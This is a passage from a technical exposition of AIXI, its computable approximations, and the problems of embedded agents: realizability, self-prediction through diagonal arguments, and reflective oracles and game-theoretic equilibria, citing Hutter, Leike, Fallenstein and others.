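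AIXItl therefore searches through programs for acting instead of programs for environments. Each program reads the history and outputs an action and a rating, an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. If AIXItl followed the highest rating, it would often follow programs whose ratings are too high. Hutter therefore admits only programs whose ratings provably never exceed the reward that AIXI would expect from them.

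1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of a chosen length and check whether it is a proof that some program never overrates itself.
2. Keep the programs that have such a proof, and discard any that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history so far, for at most $t$ steps. Give a rating of 0 to any program that has not answered by then.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.
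5. Receive the next percept, add it to the history and return to step 3.

The computing time for each cycle is of the order of $2^l \cdot t$. If programs are limited to 100 bits, AIXItl has to consider about $2^{100}$ of them, or $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that could finish a billion billion programs every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. 100 bits is about twelve characters of text, and each further bit doubles the time. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. With proofs of 200 bits, AIXItl would have to check $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ strings, though it does this only once and not in every cycle.

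Hutter proves that AIXItl's chosen action always has a rating at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overrates itself. He also lists ways a better agent could fall outside this comparison. A program might choose well but be unable to back its choices with a high rating, or it might never overrate itself without having a short proof of this. Programs also have to take over from one another in the middle of a plan, and Hutter notes that it is difficult to continue another player's game of chess.

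As the limits on time, program length and proof length grow, the best ratings approach the reward that AIXI would expect. Hutter therefore expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense". This argument is stronger than the analogy with the chess player, but it does not prove what the agent will do.

One of Hutter's examples shows how much the time limit can matter. An agent receives a message encrypted with RSA, along with the public key. AIXI has almost nothing to learn, because a very short program can recover the message by finding the prime factors of the key. The program is extremely slow, but AIXI weights programs only by their length. AIXItl would need an impractical amount of time to find the factors. Hutter regards separating how much an agent must observe from how long it must compute as a key insight of his theory. An embedded agent can't rely on that separation,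 because its world keeps changing while it factors the key.

### Approximations that can run

Researchers who wanted a working program gave up AIXI's universality. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which replaced the exhaustive search of futures with random sampling, and the mixture of all programs with a mixture of a much smaller family of predictors. Their agent learned small games from scratch, including noughts and crosses and a reduced version of Pac-Man. More sampling brings the agent's plans closer to the best ones for this smaller family, but does not restore the environments that the family leaves out.

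*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes an agent called AIQI that does not model the environment. Instead, it uses induction to predict its total reward over a fixed number of future steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. The rounding error is always less than $1/M$, so this part of the approximation has a known error bound, which limit computability does not provide.

Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms for approximating AIXI are still impractical, but they think these algorithms suggest that an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure can rise steadily with more computing power and data. For brute-force versions, the computing power needed for each equal gain in score grows very rapidly, as expected from the doubling in AIXItl. So far, AIXI's only problem seems to be that it is impractical.

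### Which AIXI the approximations approach

Claims that an agent is getting closer to AIXI assume a particular universal machine. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors by only a constant. Leike and Hutter know of no such result for AIXI's rewards, and they prove that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI behave almost arbitrarily badly.

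The main example is the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI expects no further reward if it departs from some computable policy, such as doing nothing. This prior combines AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments with an environment that stops all rewards after a departure but otherwise behaves exactly like that mixture. The second environment gets 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. The result is still a universal prior, since every environment in the class keeps some weight.

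While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the combined prior predict exactly the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights. If rewards range from 0 to 1, departing from the policy is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, because only the ordinary mixture would give any reward afterwards. AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to bring a reward of more than 0.01. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a prior of this kind can hold AIXI to a policy that gets every third bit right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

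Such machines are hard to exclude as contrived, because the one in this example needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The ordinary machine needs more bits to imitate the dogmatic one, including a description of the policy, but that description can be short if the policy is simple. One could require that an acceptable machine and some reference machine be able to imitate each other with few extra bits, but someone would then have to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried to solve this problem by comparing how many bits all universal machines need to imitate one another, but found that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

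Once the universal machine is fixed, there is still a single highest score, and computable agents can come as close to it as one likes. But Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a universal machine whose weights give it a score almost as high as AIXI's. They also prove that an AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum under the weights of another. So "closer to AIXI" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a machine, and AIXI's definition gives no grounds for choosing one. The frictionless plane does not have this problem, because there is only one way for a plane to be frictionless. AIXI is better thought of as a family of ideals, one for each universal machine. These results do not show that any of those ideals is impossible, since each is consistent.

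In the same paper, Leike and Hutter prove that another of AIXI's optimality properties holds for every policy, so it does not set AIXI apart. The property, which Hutter had repeated in 2012, is that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, one can always construct another environment that reproduces the history up to a point where the two policies differ, then rewards the given policy forever and punishes the rival. AIXI's class contains all such environments.

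Leike and Hutter attribute these problems to a lack of exploration. Because AIXI discounts distant rewards, it has to start exploiting its beliefs before experience has corrected the bias in its prior. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling as a remedy. With this method, the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI in another way. The gap between its expected reward and the best available, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

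Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right standard. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it assigns a high probability to their being harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by entering an inescapable trap, because no better action is then available. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains more generally that better guarantees are hard to prove because an agent meant to succeed in a vast range of environments cannot rely on the usual simplifying assumptions about them.

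### Whether the agent has to be larger than its world

Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI's size as well as its power, because an agent inside its world seems too small to store an accurate, detailed model of that world.

Size is part of the problem, because an agent that is only part of a world has fewer states than the whole world. Suppose a world consists of 20 bits, 10 of which make up the agent. The world has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible states, and the agent has $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If the agent uses its own state to record the world's state, each record has to cover 1,024 different world states on average, and the agent can't tell them apart. Better programming won't help, because the agent doesn't have enough states.

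Describing a world's laws can take even more room than describing its state. In this world, a law is a rule that gives the next state for each of the 1,048,576 states. There are $(2^{20})^{2^{20}}$ such rules, so specifying an arbitrary one takes about 21 million bits. The world holds only 20 bits, so most of its possible laws would not fit into it, let alone into the agent.

It does not follow that an agent can never contain a complete description of its world. The description would have to include the agent, and therefore the description itself, which seems to require a description within a description without end. But a program can avoid this regress. Programmers write programs known as quines, which print their own source code. The following instruction does the same in English:

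Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out all of it, even though it contains only one half of itself and a rule for producing the rest. Programs in any ordinary programming language can use the same method to obtain their own source code and calculate with it. Demski and Garrabrant use this method in an example where an agent's program and its universe's program refer to each other.

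A regular world can also have a very short description, however large it is. Hutter gives the example of chemistry, whose complexity emerges from simple physical laws. In the 20-bit world, the state might start at 0 and go up by 1 at each step, returning to 0 after 1,048,575. This rule describes the world's entire history, including everything that happens to the agent's own bits. Ten bits are too few to store the rule, but the length of a description depends on the world's regularity, not its size. A larger agent in a vastly larger world might well have room for such a description.

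Even in the counting world, the agent's state does not determine the world's state. Whichever 10 of the 20 bits make up the agent, they take each of their 1,024 values 1,024 times before the count starts again. A complete description of the world may therefore fit inside the agent, while a separate record for every state of the world does not. Demski and Garrabrant are right about detailed records of the present, but they go too far if they mean that no embedded agent can have a single correct hypothesis about how its world works. This does not show that the agent could run such a description fast enough to learn anything useful.

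AIXI weighs every program, so it must store infinitely many hypotheses. No finite machine can do this, but a consistent world can be infinite. Suppose the world is an endless tape and the agent occupies every second square. The agent's squares can be paired one-to-one with the squares of the whole tape, so the agent has as many squares as its world and the counting argument does not apply.

A finite world can contain a machine that behaves like AIXI. Leike and Hutter remark that for any fixed lifetime, with finitely many actions and percepts, AIXI's policy is a finite table and therefore computable. (Their result that AIXI is uncomputable with a finite lifetime concerns a single program that would have to work for every lifetime.) A machine that stored the right table would behave exactly as AIXI does until that lifetime ended, and it could be much smaller than its world. Size alone therefore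 does not rule out AIXI as a model of an embedded agent.

### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

A small agent will probably still violate realizability, the assumption that its hypothesis class contains the true environment. If it can hold only a thousand hypotheses and its world could follow any of millions of laws, it will usually lack the correct one. Demski and Garrabrant observe that several theoretical guarantees then fail, though one useful guarantee about prediction still holds.

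Consider an agent that predicts a sequence with a mixture $M$ of several hypotheses $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$, which have prior weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$. The probability that the mixture gives to a sequence $x$ is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x) \;\ge\; w_j\,\nu_j(x).$$

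A common way to score a predictor is by its logarithmic loss. At each step, the loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. It is 0 bits if the predictor was certain and correct, 1 bit if it gave a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if it gave 1/1,024. Since the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, the total loss on $x$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability of $x$. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides of the inequality gives

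$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu_j(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_j}.$$

If a predictor has a prior weight of $2^{-10}$, the last term is 10, so that predictor can beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Over a million steps, this averages at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per step. The derivation makes no assumptions about the source of the sequence, so the bound holds even if the source is uncomputable or is an opponent who knows how the mixture works. Leike and Hutter call the inequality "dominance" and treat it as crucial to proving that Solomonoff's method predicts well.

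However, the bound compares the mixture only with its own hypotheses, not with the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent has only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, with equal prior weights. If 500 of 1,000 tosses are heads, each hypothesis has a total loss of about 1,085 bits, and so does the mixture. This satisfies the guarantee that the mixture loses at most 1 bit more than the better hypothesis. But a predictor that knew the coin was fair would have lost only 1,000 bits, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of tosses.

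The same coin illustrates other things that an agent loses without realizability.

- Its beliefs may never settle. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. The lead of heads over tails wanders up and down without limit, so the agent will swing between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other for ever.
- Its confidence is no longer a sign that it is right. Whenever heads are ahead by ten, the agent gives odds of 1,024 to 1 to a false hypothesis.
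- Its predictions need not approach the true probabilities. For a computable source, Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors of his predictor, added up over all time, come to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. His theorem does not cover a source outside the class.

The bound guarantees less for an agent that has to act than for one that only predicts. It covers only the percepts the agent receives after the actions it takes, but AIXI chooses by comparing what would follow from each of several actions. Leike and Hutter note that even when realizability holds, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not the value of those it doesn't take.

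Logarithmic loss also doesn't measure how much an error matters to the agent. The mixture can incur all 10 bits of its extra loss on one event, by giving it a probability of 1/1,024 when a better predictor gave it a probability of 1. If that event is the collapse of a bridge the agent is about to cross, the agent can be destroyed even if it predicts everything else accurately.

The results about AIXI's actions all depend on the hypothesis class. AIXI learns the value of its own policy if the true environment is in the class, and the guarantee for BayesExp has the same condition. AIXI's policy also has the highest expected reward averaged over the class, and this holds whatever the true environment is. But an environment outside the class contributes nothing to that average, so the result implies nothing about how well AIXI would do there.

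Allowing longer programs can restore realizability when a world is merely complicated, but not when it contains a process that no program in the class describes. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI's own choice of actions is such a process.

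## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

The strongest argument that AIXI is impossible for an embedded agent is that a predictor's forecasts can affect the world it is part of, and in some worlds every forecast it could make would turn out false. More memory and time would ease many of the difficulties described so far, but this argument does not depend on limits to either.

### A program that does the opposite

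The town whose builders reversed the published map is one such world. Diagonalisation generalises this argument to any predictor. Let $P$ be a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit.

1. Write a second program, $W$, that contains a copy of $P$.
2. At each step, $W$ runs $P$ on the sequence so far to obtain its forecast.
3. $W$ outputs 1 if the forecast is 0, and 0 if the forecast is 1.
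4. Use $P$ to predict the output of $W$. Every forecast is wrong.

$W$ is deterministic and only a little longer than $P$. A larger predictor that contained a copy of $W$ would predict every bit of $W$'s output correctly, but the same four steps would produce another program whose output the larger predictor fails to predict. So no program predicts every computable sequence. Extra computing power does not help if $W$ has it too. If $P$ uses a halting oracle, then $W$ needs one as well, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

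Forecasting probabilities does not help either. Let $W$ output the bit to which $P$ assigns the lower probability, or 0 if $P$ assigns 1/2 to both. $P$ then never assigns the next bit a probability above 1/2, so its logarithmic loss is at least 1 bit per step, no better than treating each bit as a fair coin toss. If $P$ always forecasts 1/2, $W$ outputs only 0s, and $P$ fails to predict even a constant sequence.

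The argument assumes that $P$ produces a definite forecast and that $W$ can obtain it in time. A predictor outside the world can keep its forecasts hidden, but an embedded predictor is made of the same material as its surroundings, so another part of the world might obtain its forecasts by running a copy of it. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, remark that one could run such a copy of a real predictor.

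### Why AIXI gives no weight to another AIXI

The diagonal argument doesn't apply to AIXI because none of the programs it considers can run AIXI, so none of them can do the opposite of what AIXI predicts. But for the same reason, AIXI can't consider a world in which it observes the choices of another AIXI.

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world where all it observes is what a second AIXI does, so AIXI gives that world no weight. The second AIXI takes one definite action in each cycle, so a hypothesis describing this world would give that action a probability of 1. Because AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable, a program could raise its estimates for all the actions until one of them passed 1/2, and that action would be the second AIXI's choice. The program would then be computing AIXI's policy, which Leike and Hutter proved that no program can do. A nearly optimal AIXI has the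 same problem, because Meulemans and colleagues note that it is limit computable but still not lower semicomputable.

Fallenstein and colleagues conclude that AIXI cannot accurately model a game in which its opponent is another AIXI. A program with a long enough lookup table can match any finite stretch of the opponent's play, but it will fail once the game runs past the end of the table, so AIXI may go on discarding such programs for ever.

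Letting AIXI consider more powerful hypotheses, the obvious remedy, also makes the agent harder to compute. Solomonoff's method has to produce a forecast even when some of the programs it considers run for ever without printing another bit, and a halting oracle would let it recognise those programs. If the hypotheses could also use the halting oracle, the agent would need a stronger one, because a halting oracle covers only programs that don't use it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the resulting hierarchy, in which each type of machine can answer questions about the types below it but not about its own. At every level, the agent is above all the worlds it can consider. An embedded agent can't be above its own world, so the problem looks like a conflict between AIXI's assumptions and being embedded rather than a shortage of resources.

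### What an observer inside a system cannot find out

Other results suggest that the difficulty is not unique to AIXI. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. His result covers both classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or randomly.

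A world of two bits illustrates why. The left bit is the observer, which tries to record the value of the right bit. When the record is correct, the world is in state 00 or 11, and the observer's own state determines which. But the world can also be in state 01 or 10, where the record is wrong, and an observer in state 0 can't tell 00 from 01. Adding more bits to the observer, even infinitely many, doesn't help as long as the rest of the world can vary while the observer stays the same.

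Breuer's theorem is less damaging to AIXI than it looks, because AIXI needs to predict its percepts, not know the exact state of its world.

David Wolpert's results are closer to the diagonal argument. In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, he proved that no physical computer can correctly predict the future of every system outside it before that future arrives. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) extended the approach to "inference devices", which include anything that observes, predicts or remembers. These results do not depend on the particular laws of physics. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states two of the limits. The first is that every inference device has some quantity it cannot infer. The second is that two devices cannot each infer the other if they are "distinguishable", which roughly means that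 how one is set up does not restrict how the other can be set up. Both limits hold even in a finite universe and for devices more powerful than a Turing machine.

Suppose devices A and B answer only yes or no, and their users can set them to any pair of questions. One user sets A to the question "Will B answer yes?" and the other sets B to the question "Will A answer no?" The two answers must be the same for A to be right and different for B to be right, so at least one device is wrong, however well both are built. The argument requires that the users can choose the questions independently and that each device has to give a definite answer.

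Wolpert also defines a stronger kind of inference device, analogous to a universal Turing machine, and proves that no universe can contain more than one. If an ideal agent had to be a device of this kind, a world could contain at most one ideal agent. His general limits, however, show only that every device gets something wrong. They leave open whether it gets much wrong, or is wrong about anything it needs to know.

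### Players who try to predict each other

What a device gets wrong matters when two agents compete. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each knows the other's source code. If the first is going to play heads and the second predicts this, the second will play tails. But if the first predicts that in turn, it will play tails as well. No pair of choices lets both players predict correctly and play to win. If each player tries to predict the other by running its program, neither ever finishes. The paper quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine could predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part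 in the game.

Demski and Garrabrant argue from such cases that self-reference makes an accurate model of the world "not just wildly impractical, but in a certain sense impossible". Their point about realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, is close to Hollis and Nell's distinction. They say this assumption may be unrealistic in machine learning but is usually consistent, whereas in games it may be inconsistent.

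Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each learning how the others play and choosing the best reply to its current beliefs. They proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy, provided that every player's prior gives some probability to the policies the others actually use. It is hard to find a set of policies that meets this condition, because the set must also contain the players' best replies to their beliefs over the set.

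*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its example starts with a set of policies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The set contains one such policy for each round, and one that never defects first. If a player believes that its opponent uses one of these policies, its best reply is also in the set. This is no longer true if the set also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who thinks its opponent might use tit for tat may do best by trying to restore cooperation after both sides have defected, and no policy in the enlarged set does that.

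Making the set as large as possible is no solution. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the set of all policies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so there is usually no useful way to spread a prior over it. There are also proofs that some natural requirements conflict. For games of the same general type as matching pennies, John Nachbar showed that no set of policies can have all four of these properties:

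- The players learn to predict one another.
- The set stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every policy in the set that randomises, there is one that does not randomise and takes only actions to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

Until 2015, the only known solutions to the grain-of-truth problem were small sets of policies, such as one for the Prisoner's Dilemma. By then it was reasonable to suspect that an ideal learner could not model a world containing other learners as capable as itself.

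### Reflective oracles

The newspaper forecast of bridge traffic shows where the argument might fail. It came true because the drivers' response varied smoothly with the forecast. The program $W$ responds abruptly, because a tiny change in a probability near 1/2 reverses its output. A world could not respond this way if nothing in it could determine exactly which side of 1/2 the forecast was on.

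A reflective oracle works on this principle. It replies to queries about probabilistic Turing machines, which are programs that can toss coins, and these machines may themselves consult the oracle. A query $(T, x, p)$ names a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1, and asks roughly whether $T$ is more likely than $p$ to output 1. The oracle $O$ replies 1 for yes or 0 for no, and it may pick its reply at random, independently each time. Write $\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x)$ for the probability that $T$, given $x$ and access to $O$, outputs 1. In Leike and colleagues' definition, $O$ is reflective if for every query

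$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T, x, p) = 1,$$
$$\lambda_T^O(0 \mid x) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T, x, p) = 0.$$

If neither condition applies, the oracle may reply 0, reply 1, or choose between them at random. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must reply 1 for any $p$ below 0.6 and 0 for any $p$ above 0.7, but it may give either reply for $p$ from 0.6 to 0.7. If a machine always stops, the oracle may give either reply only when $p$ equals the machine's probability of outputting 1.

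Now consider a program $T$ that asks the oracle whether $T$ is more likely than 1/2 to output 1, and then outputs the opposite of the reply. It can refer to itself in the same way as a program that prints its own source code. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle replies 1. The program then outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$, and there are three cases:

- If $1 - r$ is more than 1/2, the oracle must always reply 1, so $r = 1$ and $1 - r = 0$, a contradiction.
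- If $1 - r$ is less than 1/2, the oracle must always reply 0, so $r = 0$ and $1 - r = 1$, another contradiction.
- If $1 - r$ is exactly 1/2, the oracle may reply as it likes, and $r = 1/2$ is consistent.

So the only consistent reply is a fair coin toss. The program still does the opposite of every reply, but the reply is no longer a false forecast, because the program outputs 1 half the time.

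A more elaborate program might try to detect the oracle's randomness by asking twice. Suppose the program outputs 0 if both replies are 1, and 1 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability $1 - r^2$, which must equal 1/2 by the same reasoning. The oracle then replies 1 with probability $r = \sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, and there is no contradiction.

### Why such an oracle exists

Two examples do not prove that one oracle can give consistent replies about every program at once. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove it with a fixed-point argument. Imagine two infinite lists. One gives the probability of a reply of 1 to each query, and the other gives each machine's probability of outputting 1. Begin with any entries at all, and revise each list using the other:

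1. For each query, compare the threshold $p$ with the machine's entry in the second list. If the entry is higher, change the probability of a reply of 1 to 1. If it is lower, change it to 0. If they are equal, any probability will do.
2. For each machine, look one step ahead in its computation. If the step is an ordinary one, copy the entry for the state that the machine reaches. If the step is a coin toss or a query, average the entries for the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If the machine has stopped, enter what it has output.

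Any pair of lists that this revision can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if the permitted revisions leave no gaps, and the freedom in the first step ensures that they leave none. For the program that outputs the opposite, the revised value of $r$ is 1 if the old value is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above. Without the freedom at 1/2, the revised value would jump from 1 to 0 and skip 1/2, the only consistent value.

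This proof doesn't provide a way to find the oracle, but Leike and colleagues gave a procedure that finds a limit computable one. They number all the queries and search for the replies in stages. At stage $k$, a program chooses replies to the first $k$ queries, to a precision of $2^{-k}$. It runs the machines in those queries for $k$ steps to check that the replies are consistent so far. If they are, it refines them at the next stage. If not, it goes back and tries others. There are finitely many choices at each stage, and the fixed-point proof guarantees that some sequence of choices can continue forever. So the program returns to any given stage only finitely many times, and its replies eventually settle.

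Although the oracle can be approximated in this way, no program can compute its replies in a finite time, so a program cannot work out the reply to a query about itself and then do the opposite. Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle, which would settle whether any given program stops. If it could, a machine could calculate a reply to sufficient accuracy instead of asking for it, and then contradict it without a coin toss. The reflective oracle's random replies leave out the information that such a machine would need.

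### AIXI with a reflective oracle

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to redefine Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. The hypotheses are now all the machines that can consult the oracle. Some of these may run for ever without producing the next bit, a problem that previously required a halting oracle. The predictor instead uses a series of queries to the reflective oracle. It checks whether the machine's probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then checks 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer gives another binary digit of a probability that the next bit is 1. A coin toss after each query decides whether to output that digit or continue. The first digit is therefore output with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, which makes the overall chance of outputting a 1 exactly the probability that the digits represent. This procedure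 stops with probability 1 even if the machine never does, and it gives each bit at least the probability that the machine gave it.

The redefined predictor can therefore run on a machine of the same kind as its hypotheses. Those hypotheses can include a world that consults the predictor and outputs whichever bit the predictor rates less likely. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor state that the predictor's predictions become perfect in any world that such a machine can run, including this one, where it comes to give each bit a probability of 1/2. That forecast is correct because this world's output really is random, whereas the ordinary program $W$ made it false by outputting only 0s.

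For an agent, the best action has to be within reach of the oracle as well. Leike and colleagues prove that it is. Suppose the agent has two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with expected rewards $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle whether a certain machine is more likely than 1/2 to output 1, where the machine's probability of doing so is

$$\frac{V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1}{2}.$$

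If $\alpha$ is worth 0.7 and $\beta$ is worth 0.5, this probability is 0.6, so the oracle must reply 1 and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the actions are equally good, the probability is 1/2 and the reply may be random, but either action is optimal. Ties made exact optimality hard to compute for AIXI, but the agent with a reflective oracle never has to find out whether two values are equal.

The agent's beliefs and its best policy are both in the class of things that a machine with the oracle can compute. The agent can therefore give positive probability to worlds that contain other agents of the same kind, as Leike also explains in his thesis. The class includes all environments that are computable in the strict sense, and with the right choice of oracle everything in it is limit computable. Reflective AIXI thus has a different hypothesis class from Hutter's AIXI, and it is less demanding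 in one respect. Its optimal policy can be limit computable, whereas Leike and colleagues point out that the optimal policies of agents that consider every lower semicomputable environment are not.

### Which agents reach equilibrium

In matching pennies, each player simply acts on the oracle's reply. The first player plays heads if the reply is that the second is more likely to play heads, and the second plays heads if the reply is that the first is more likely to play tails. If either player favoured one side, the other would exploit it with certainty, which would make favouring that side a mistake. The replies are therefore consistent only if both players choose heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that players who share a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium in such one-off games, and that for every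 equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it.

Those players know the game and can ask about each other. Agents that have to learn do worse, and how much worse depends on what they know and how they explore.

| Agents sharing a reflective oracle | What they know at the start | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agents | The game and one another's policies | They can play an equilibrium from the start |
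| Bayesian agents | A repeated game, but not one another's policies | Their play comes close to an equilibrium |
| Bayesian agents | Neither the game nor the policies | They may never reach an equilibrium |
| Thompson-sampling agents | Neither the game nor the policies | They approach an equilibrium in any computable game |

In 2016 Leike and colleagues wrote that the result in the second row followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, provided that the agents knew that all the others were Bayesian too. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They supply the missing construction and find that the agents don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

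The failure in the third row comes from the dogmatic priors that can also trap a single AIXI. In Leike and colleagues' example, one agent repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by replying correctly to the other's pattern, but each agent's prior keeps it playing its own pattern, even though both agents have a grain of truth. Thompson sampling avoids this failure because it makes the agent explore, but the agent's replies become nearly optimal only in situations that arise in play. It generally does not learn what would have happened in other situations.

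Wyeth and colleagues also explain how these results avoid the earlier impossibility proofs. Their set of policies lacks the third of Nachbar's properties because it contains a policy that, at step $t$, uses the oracle to predict what machine number $t$ in a list of all machines would do, and then does the opposite. Any policy that never randomises is on the list, so at the step matching its number it takes an action that the contrary policy never takes.

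A proof by Dean Foster and Peyton Young raises a more awkward problem. They add a small random amount to each player's rewards. A rational player of matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected reward, and with the random amounts added, an exact tie has probability zero. Without ties, the players either stop randomising and become exploitable or fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their rewards are computable and can't be perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. They also say that the oracle, by filling in the probabilities of machines that never stop, can shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two expected rewards exactly equal. This is a valid answer to the proof, but it means that the players' consistency depends on the oracle adjusting their beliefs with perfect precision, which nothing in an ordinary world does for the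 agents in it.

### In a world without the oracle

Reflective AIXI refutes the strongest form of the diagonal argument, because an ideal agent needs only correct probabilities, and in some consistent worlds agents of equal power have correct probabilities about one another. It is still logically impossible to give a definite, correct forecast to a world that always does the opposite. Demski and Garrabrant's suspicion that realizability is inconsistent in games is therefore right about deterministic players and many sets of policies, but not about every set. They accept this and call reflective oracles a very general solution.

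The implications for a world like ours are less clear. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor say that the real world does not contain reflective oracles. Like a halting oracle, a reflective oracle is logically possible, but no ordinary computation can provide one.

Because the oracle is limit computable, an ordinary computer can run the search for consistent replies and use the ones it has reached, which seems to narrow the gap. But an agent that stops the search at some point is an ordinary program, so the diagonal argument applies to it. Another program can run the same search to the same point and do the opposite of what the agent predicts. With more computing power, the agent could search further and predict that program correctly, but not a program whose computing power had grown by the same amount.

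Whether the ideal passes the test by degrees therefore depends on what one holds fixed. More computing power can bring the agent closer to correct predictions if the rest of the world stays the same, but it need not bring the agent any closer to predicting its equals if its world always contains them. Game theory does offer such an agent a defence that takes little computation. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a coin that its opponent can't see wins half the time on average, however clever the opponent is. This matches its equilibrium result and needs no oracle. But the player achieves it by making itself unpredictable, not by predicting its opponent, and in most games the right probabilities are much harder to work out.

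The agents also have to share the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a road and both want to keep to the same side. The oracle could consistently reply either that everybody keeps left or that everybody keeps right. If the drivers used different oracles, each could be certain but wrong about what the other would do, and they would crash. A shared oracle therefore settles which equilibrium the agents will play, besides letting them reason perfectly. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify this assumption for people in general. They consider it more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

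Demski and Garrabrant object that agents with reflective oracles still resemble AIXI in having unlimited processing power and knowing all the consequences of their beliefs. A real agent trying to predict another reasoner may know the other's source code and still not know what the code will output, because it hasn't had time to work it out. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor likewise expect real systems to need a way to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another, and they present their reflective agents only as a step towards a theory of this.

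The oracle leaves one part of AIXI's separation from its world in place. Meulemans and colleagues describe the result as a solution to the grain-of-truth problem for decoupled agents, their term for dualistic ones. Reflective AIXI can consider a world that contains a machine running its own program. But each of its hypotheses still receives the agent's action as an input from outside, so the agent can vary its action while holding the other machine's choice fixed, even though the two run the same program.

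## Choosing an action that one could already predict

AIXI has no trouble comparing actions, because its hypotheses treat an action as an input. Demski and Garrabrant write this kind of choice, which is typical of decision theory and AI, as

$$\underset{a}{\arg\max}\; f(a),$$

where $f$ gives the value of each action $a$. An observer who could predict which action AIXI will take would not disturb the comparison, since $f$ has a value for the other actions too. Reflective AIXI compares actions in the same way.

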